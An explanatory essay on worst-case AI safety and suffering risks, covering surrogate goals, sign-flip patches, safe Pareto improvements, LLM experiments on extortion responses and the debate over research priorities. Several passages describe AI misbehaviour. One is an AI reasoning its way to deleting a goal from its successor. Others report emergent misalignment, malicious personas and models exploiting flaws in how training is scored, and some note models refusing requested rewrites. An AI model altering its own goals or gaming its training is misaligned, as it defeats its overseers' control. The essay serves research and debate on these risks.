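Yudkowsky had accidents in mind as well as extortion. His version adds a term, W, to humanity's values, V. According to W, the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters written on it. If a sign flip makes the AI minimise V + W instead of maximising it, the AI fills the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

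Protecting against a sign flip requires more of the surrogate goal than deflecting a threat does. If only the first sphere or piece of paper counted, a reversed AI would make one and then use all its remaining resources to minimise V. The harm counted by W has to keep growing as the AI makes more, and each unit of matter has to be able to reduce W by more than it could reduce V. A goal that applies only during threats would probably not help, since a flip involves no threat. W would not help either if the error reversed only V. Giving W a large extra weight would add some safety against flips, but extortionists would then need fewer resources to put pressure on the AI.

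Yudkowsky thinks his own patch would fail. The AI would notice that the only reason anyone has to write the string is that the AI minds it. Removing W from its successor's goals would therefore make the string less likely to be written, so W itself gives the AI a reason to remove W. He considers replacing the string with an event that would happen at least once even if W were removed, but then W needs a weight that leads the AI to spend only a little effort on preventing that event.

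Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its modified goals. He doesn't think the problem is insurmountable, though he admits that it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment, and a ban on all further changes might block good ones. He also suggests agents that follow updateless decision theory, choosing the best overall policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. If taking threats against the sphere seriously is the best policy for achieving U, such an agent will follow it without needing a new goal that it could later delete.

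Yudkowsky prefers what he calls hyperexistential separation. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than death for everyone, and the principle is to keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce such an outcome. An early AI built for limited tasks would not contain a full account of human values, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. Its trainers would label death and anything worse simply as "bad". Reversing the AI's goal would then not make it aim for torture, because nothing in the goal would mark torture as worse than death. The drawback is that developers would have to give up on having an early AI learn everything humans value. The principle is also harder to apply to a language model, because it has learned from human writing that describes at length what people fear most, although what a model has learned is not necessarily part of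 its goal.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed a utility function that, under certain assumptions, leads to a good outcome whether it is maximised or minimised. It scores one excellent outcome at 1, a different excellent outcome at −1 and everything else at 0. But someone would have to specify both outcomes correctly, and alignment researchers don't yet know how to specify even one.

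### Would everyone bargain harder?

In 2021, the researcher Vojta Kovarik objected that people who know about surrogate goals will behave differently because of them. In his example, bandits rob a caravan. If their weapons are real, the caravan ends up with 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting, so it gives in. Suppose caravans promise to treat harmless weapons as if they were real, and the bandits switch to harmless ones. Giving in is now worth 4 to the caravan, but resisting is worth 9 because the bandits can't hurt it. With these payoffs, merchants gain by sending out caravans that resist as long as more than half of the bandits use harmless weapons. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real weapons.

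This can happen even if no merchant cheats deliberately, because tougher caravans earn more and so may become more common. Kovarik guessed, with about 75% confidence, that surrogate goals would mostly let agents do what they could already do with contracts and some openness about their plans. He still thought the idea worth studying and expected it to work in some settings.

Oesterheld answered that he and Baumann already knew about this condition, and that it is often realistic. He agreed that it would be a problem if someone planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and let that plan change their other decisions in the meantime. But an agent that immediately changes its own goals makes all its later decisions with the new goals, so it has no reason to take threats against the sphere lightly. Oesterheld also imagined two parties who send lawyers to negotiate, under contracts that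 pay the lawyers as if the harmless threats were real. The lawyers would then bargain as seriously as before, even if their clients begged them to be tougher. Oesterheld conceded, however, that the clients might hire more aggressive lawyers.

Another commenter thought the caravan should make a stronger promise, to resist exactly as often as it would have if harmless weapons had never come into use. Kovarik agreed that this would solve the problem but had "no clue" how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world without those weapons might differ from ours in so many ways. He found the commitment more realistic for an AI so powerful that it had no rivals on its own planet.

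DiGiovanni treats a version of this question as unsolved in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research plan. An AI might demand 60% of some resource whether or not its rival agrees to make conflict less harmful, so the rival loses nothing by agreeing. Yet the AI might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. The prospect of a milder conflict has then led the AI to demand more, which makes the more harmful kind of conflict more likely if the rival refuses.

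### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a strategic situation that leaves every party at least as well off however the original would have been played. A surrogate goal that works as intended is roughly a special case. In another, which DiGiovanni describes, two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. (The simulation would have to leave out anything that can suffer.)

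*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare. In its version, "Chicken with Concede", Player 2 can also concede. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

| Original game | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
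|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, which the players could share. Before playing, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and to let the answers determine what they actually do and who pays whom. With the right agreement, they play this game instead:

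| Token game | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 1 actually dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which averages −2 each. Every payoff v from the first two columns of the original has become 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. For example, in the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six in either game. Even if the players disagree about who would have backed down, both can see that every result is at least as good as the one it replaces.

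The argument assumes that the players will treat the two games alike, which Kovarik questions. The harm is also only reduced, since the players still sometimes carry out the collision.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider deals with an outsider. The players agree always to choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and to make payments that give each of them what the token game would have given. Beforehand, they sell the outsider a security that pays whatever is left over. They split the price, so both gain whatever the token game's outcome would have been. In a symmetric version of Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome totals 6 except when both dare, which totals −18. The security therefore pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises the players'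 expected total from about 5.33 to 6.

They prove that such a deal exists for almost every game. Suppose an outsider thinks that all the outcomes left after removing clearly inferior actions are possible, and no others, and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. Then a safe Pareto improvement exists unless all those outcomes have the same total payoff and no removed outcome has a higher total. The proof assumes that payments lose nothing in transfer, that everyone trusts the commitments, that the outsider cannot influence the game, and that the players learn nothing about each other from the price. Two AIs on the brink of war may not meet any of these conditions.

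Each side may reject an improvement that would benefit everyone because it fears that accepting will look weak. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study agents that submit computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program computes the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, switches to a better one that both programs propose. The paper proves that self-interested agents would use such programs, provided they don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly.

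DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models react to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

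The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, further training on examples of the desired responses. The third method had three steps. A model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model had no information in the final step that the original threat was harmless, and its response couldn't treat the threat as less serious for that reason. In the fourth method, a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

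Fine-tuning did best at making responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary threats. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers measured the mismatch as the squared difference between the probabilities of giving in to the two kinds of threat, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, but the simple prompt altered them.

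To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, shifting the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The shift was a little over 5% for the simple prompt when models could reason before answering, about 9% for fine-tuned models, and more than 10% for the simple prompt without reasoning, a shift the researchers consider unacceptable in most circumstances. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up.

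These results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were about two years old or more when the paper appeared. The three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats and gave valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models then only had to match the behaviour those prompts produced, whether or not it was sensible.

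The scenarios contained no real opponent, so nobody has tested whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. In the version the researchers tested, the agent cares equally about both goals, so a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but that would also change its behaviour towards threateners who have never heard of the surrogate goal. They also left out longer negotiations, third parties and responses other than giving in or refusing. For example, a restaurant owner might answer threatened rumours with an advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

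## How was the essay received, and does worst-case safety differ from alignment?

Even an AI that shares human values could benefit from a surrogate goal, because other agents could still threaten it. Baumann therefore treats worst-case safety as a separate field. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he argues that an aligned AI could still lead to s-risks, and that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the best way to prevent them. But he expects few hard choices between aligning an AI and adding precautions against suffering, because people will design these systems from scratch.

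Baumann judges where an extra researcher should go by three criteria: importance, tractability and neglect. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of helping others, often use these criteria to compare causes.

### Importance

Baumann assumes that advanced AI will transform the long-term future. Given that, he thinks the choice between worst-case safety and alignment depends mainly on values. People who think preventing severe suffering matters most will prefer worst-case safety, and people who place great value on a utopia will prefer alignment.

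In a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baumann separated values from facts with two ratios that he credits to David Althaus, a researcher on s-risks. The N-ratio is the weight someone gives to suffering compared with happiness. The E-ratio is how much happiness they expect the future to contain per unit of suffering. Someone whose N is larger than their E expects the future to be bad overall, but this doesn't settle what to work on. If a year's work could either prevent 1 unit of expected suffering or add 50 units of expected happiness, preventing suffering is better whenever N is above 50, whatever E is.

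Baumann guessed that values explain more of the disagreement than facts do. He imagined someone with his own beliefs about the future but the values of Will MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He thought this person would probably have some concern about s-risks but would not make them a top priority. This is a large concession, because the case for putting s-risks first would then mostly persuade people who already give suffering a lot of weight.

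Such people may not be rare. A participant in the thread cited a small online survey in which Tomasik asked how many extra years of happy life would persuade people to burn for one minute. More than 40% said no number would. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, about a third of respondents said a future civilisation should strive to minimise suffering, the most common answer. The participant called both surveys weak evidence. A person's refusal to burn for a minute also doesn't settle how to weigh one being's suffering against another's happiness.

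Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, raises a different problem for *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann's 2022 book on s-risks. Baumann multiplies the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be, so an outcome with any probability above zero can become the top priority if it is bad enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Rozas admits that nobody has a good alternative to the method. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 1 in 1,000, a chance many people would insure against. The objection has more force against a single mechanism such as the sign flip, where some estimates fall below one in a million. It also applies to an argument for optimism about the future made by one participant in the forum thread, who cited a small chance of a future designed for happiness, so valuable that it dominates the calculation on many moral views.

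Rozas also questions the definition of an s-risk. In Rozas's example, people settle the universe and everyone has a wonderful life, apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough people, the total suffering would be astronomical, so this future would count as an s-risk. Baumann acknowledges in the thread that s-risks vary in severity by many orders of magnitude and that the usual definition hides this.

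### Tractability

Like Gloor before him, Baumann thinks that preventing particular bad outcomes is plausibly somewhat easier than alignment. He adds that it may not be much easier if the main difficulty is getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. A rule against mindcrime, for example, would also need such a guarantee.

It may also be too early for useful work, since a new kind of AI could make today's research irrelevant. Baumann replies that this applies equally to alignment, so worst-case safety is at least as tractable. That conclusion seems too quick, because alignment researchers can test a method on what current models do for their users, while nobody has a case of astronomical suffering to test methods on, or a way to check whether a simulated worker suffers. According to a second-hand account in the forum thread, Paul Christiano said in a podcast that s-risks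 seem less tractable than alignment, though he also expressed some enthusiasm for working on them.

Dawn Drescher, in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, takes the opposite view. Drescher points out that at a shooting range, it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. Alignment also tries to give AIs values that most possible AIs would resist. But if researchers found good ways to avoid destructive conflict, any fairly rational AI would adopt them voluntarily. Drescher's example is escrow, in which a third party holds the goods until both sides have delivered, so that two people who don't trust each other can trade when they might otherwise have fought.

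A commenter asked why intelligent AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. Another, who also considered AI conflict a top priority, agreed that Drescher's argument was a poor reason to work on it. This commenter thought a better reason was that some rational AIs would not avoid conflict by default, so developers need to steer towards those that would. Drescher replied that there may be several incompatible ways to reach a bargain, each suiting a different party, so the two sides first have to agree on a method. Groups of intelligent people have also gone badly wrong by misjudging a bluff. These replies explain why conflict might persist, but they also weaken the claim that a solution would spread by itself.

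### Neglect

In 2018, Baumann described worst-case safety as "about as neglected as it gets" and expected this to continue. Companies have a reason to align their systems, since a powerful AI that doesn't reliably do what its users want has little economic value. He saw no similar incentive to guard against s-risks.

This argument is most convincing for mindcrime, because the victims would be simulated minds, not customers. It is less convincing for threats, since a company whose AI agent gives in to extortion loses money. Companies may also underinvest in alignment if the failures stay hidden until after the product is sold.

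The field remains small. Drescher guessed that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks from AI as on alignment. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Cook (2025) sought $400,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work in 2026, and the Center for Reducing Suffering set a target of $200,000 in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Baumann noted in the forum thread that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, did not focus on s-risks.

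Some of this work has nevertheless attracted interest from the large AI companies. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can give it a malicious persona in unrelated situations. Cook reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both followed it up. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, in which a model is told during training to show the bad behaviour, so that it is less likely to do so when it hasn't been told to. Anthropic found that this reduced the misalignment that can develop when a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training is scored.

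The Center studies malicious personas because it considers them especially worrying for s-risks, but AI companies have their own reasons not to sell a malicious assistant. Baumann's prediction may therefore hold only where the Center's interests and the companies' interests differ. Safe Pareto improvements could be such a case. At the end of 2025, the Center was still drafting policies on them to propose to AI companies.

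### Would the overlap be a coincidence?

A reader of Baumann's 2018 post objected to the phrase "striking coincidence", arguing that a good general method of alignment might also be the best protection against s-risks. Google uses the same algorithms to answer unrelated searches, and a program that sorts numbers can easily be adapted to sort words. The comparison is limited because engineers who test a search engine mainly on common searches may miss its failures on rare ones.

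The next commenter is evidently Gloor, since he refers to the ideas in *Suffering-focused AI safety* as his own. He agreed that it was not obvious that the research most useful against s-risks would coincide with general alignment research. He wrote that if most of the danger came from misaligned AI, people who want to reduce s-risks should simply work on the top priorities in alignment. But he thought that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had tried to align AI at all. He was mainly worried about alignment that works well in some respects while the overall result goes wrong, so he found it very unlikely that the two kinds of research would coincide completely.

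Baumann replied that alignment is general-purpose in the sense that someone could align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, which would make alignment and worst-case safety identical, with some caveats. In practice, he expected people to choose "human values" or an economic goal instead. He allowed that one could see this as a problem of persuading people to choose a different goal, which is no longer technical, whereas he defines worst-case safety as technical work.

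He also doubted Gloor's claim about the worst failures. A completely misaligned AI might cause suffering as a by-product or fight aligned AIs. Some designs between full alignment and full misalignment may be much more dangerous than either extreme, but others may be harmless, and it wasn't obvious to him that alignment work makes the dangerous ones more likely. Even if it did, *additional* work might not, given how much was already under way.

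Tomasik's curve of near-miss risk supports that last point, because nobody knows which side of its peak the world is on. Gloor compares against the far left of the curve, where nobody tries to align AI, but a researcher choosing what to do next needs to know how more alignment work would change the risk from here.

The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. Some invented numbers illustrate why that matters:

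| Outcome | Chance with less alignment work | Chance with more alignment work | Suffering if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 20% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Near miss | 1% | 2% | M |
| AI with unrelated goals | 79% | 48% | 1 |

The extra work doubles the chance of a near miss. Expected suffering goes from 0.81 + 0.01M to 0.53 + 0.02M, so the work still helps if a near miss is less than 28 times as bad as an AI with unrelated goals. That might be true of a universe of depressed minds, but a full sign flip would be far worse. The disagreement between Gloor and Baumann therefore depends on how common the most extreme near misses would be. Tomasik suggests that someone worried about near misses could probably do more by studying how to avoid them, for example through hyperexistential separation, than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

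### Responses to the essay itself

Few people have responded publicly to *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. The most serious criticism came from Gloor, who commented that he had come to think most of his own 2016 proposals were inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's essay for similar reasons, but didn't say which ones.

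Gloor tentatively preferred research on bargaining, threats and the related decision theory, along with surrogate goals. He also wanted to know how people could safely use an AI for a pivotal act before they had fully specified human values. A pivotal act is a single decisive step, such as stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI. Baumann discussed overlap and near misses in his reply but didn't defend his list. The criticism is worth taking seriously because Baumann had credited Gloor with the general approach, but it isn't detailed enough to count against any particular proposal.

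In a comment on the copy of *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, one reader suggested a different strategy. The reader conjectured that AI safety researchers will have only marginal influence, and that concentrated effort and simple changes are more likely to make a difference. The reader therefore thought researchers should find the simplest change that the largest coalition can support, and proposed a "right-to-exit", which presumably means that any sentient being could leave its situation or end its existence. The reader noted as a drawback that the beings who stayed would tend to give suffering too little weight.

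A reply, apparently from Baumann, asked what exactly the term meant, and the exchange ends there. The idea is simpler than defining suffering, because each being would judge its own case. But somebody would have to enforce the right against the AI that created the being, and an AI carrying out a threat would have a strong reason to deny it. Beings with animal-like minds might also be unable to use the right.

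Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the essay once, without discussing its proposals, as one of five references for the remark that extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. His position is less compatible with those proposals than the citation might suggest, because he argues that every safety mechanism for superintelligent AI will eventually fail, and he classes tripwires with methods that are temporary at best. He writes that when the stakes are existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Worst-case safety depends on rejecting this, because a safeguard that fails to save humanity could still prevent a great deal of suffering.

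### Later priorities

Research on s-risks moved in the direction Gloor preferred. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the organisation behind his institute, planned to centre its 2020 research on an agenda called *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* and to change its name. Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, now works mainly on malicious personas and safe Pareto improvements. It has also studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. The center also researches when measures meant to reduce s-risks might backfire, since many intuitive ones could increase those risks.

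Baumann's emphasis changed as well. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) begins with moral values, such as concern for animals and artificial minds, then turns to politics. He proposes reducing polarisation, keeping malevolent people out of power and making laws against extortion robust enough to cover future AI. He discusses worst-case AI safety later, where he favours preventing conflict between AI systems and calls surrogate goals "particularly promising". He doesn't mention tripwires, backup utility functions or benign test environments.

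One of the five chapters on reducing s-risks in *Avoiding the Worst* covers emerging technologies, including technical measures for AI. According to Rozas, the book pays more attention to moral advocacy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* describes the organisation as "agnostic" about how best to influence advanced AI, because nobody knows whether, when or in what form it will emerge. Baumann does not seem to have withdrawn or reaffirmed the 2017 list. Surrogate goals, which were not on the list, have lasted better in his writing than most of the proposals on it.

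### Why other longtermists give s-risks low priority

Outside this small circle, people debate s-risks in general and hardly discuss the essay. When asked for the most likely reason s-risks might not be worth working on, Baumann said they could be too unlikely, or too far in the future for anyone to influence now. He believed neither but thought he might change his mind. He had also begun to suspect that choosing between extinction risks and s-risks was a "false dichotomy", because there are many other ways to improve the long-term future.

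Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* mostly doubted that such an outcome was likely. One wrote that astronomically good and astronomically bad outcomes are both a tiny share of what an AI might aim for, but that only the good ones have powerful people working towards them. This is a fair reply to the sign flip, but it doesn't cover suffering that arises as a by-product or is used as a threat, since nobody has to want that suffering for its own sake. Another commenter thought that by-product suffering was unlikely too, but expected human sadists to torture digital copies of people, which could be run very fast and in large numbers. That commenter still ranked s-risks second among all causes.

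Drescher put the chance that several powerful AIs emerge together at perhaps 90%, and guessed that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as that. Drescher considered any probability from 0.1% to 10% about right for an s-risk occurring before or shortly after superintelligence arrives. A commenter thought the guess about s-risks was too high, because an AI that wants only paperclips would not care about a threat to simulate torture. Drescher agreed that the danger comes from AIs that are almost aligned, as Gloor had argued in 2018.

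Another explanation was that some people reject negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, and avoid the subject because they associate it with that view. Another was that some people accept the arguments but see no way to contribute. One commenter asked what a nurse who reads a book about AI is supposed to do, when even people with computer science degrees have little chance of a job at the few organisations in the field.

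In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) cover s-risks in three paragraphs marked as an optional note. They describe suffering among digital workers and simulated creatures and concede that such scenarios "may seem science-fictional". They leave out threats between AI systems, which s-risk specialists now spend much of their effort on.
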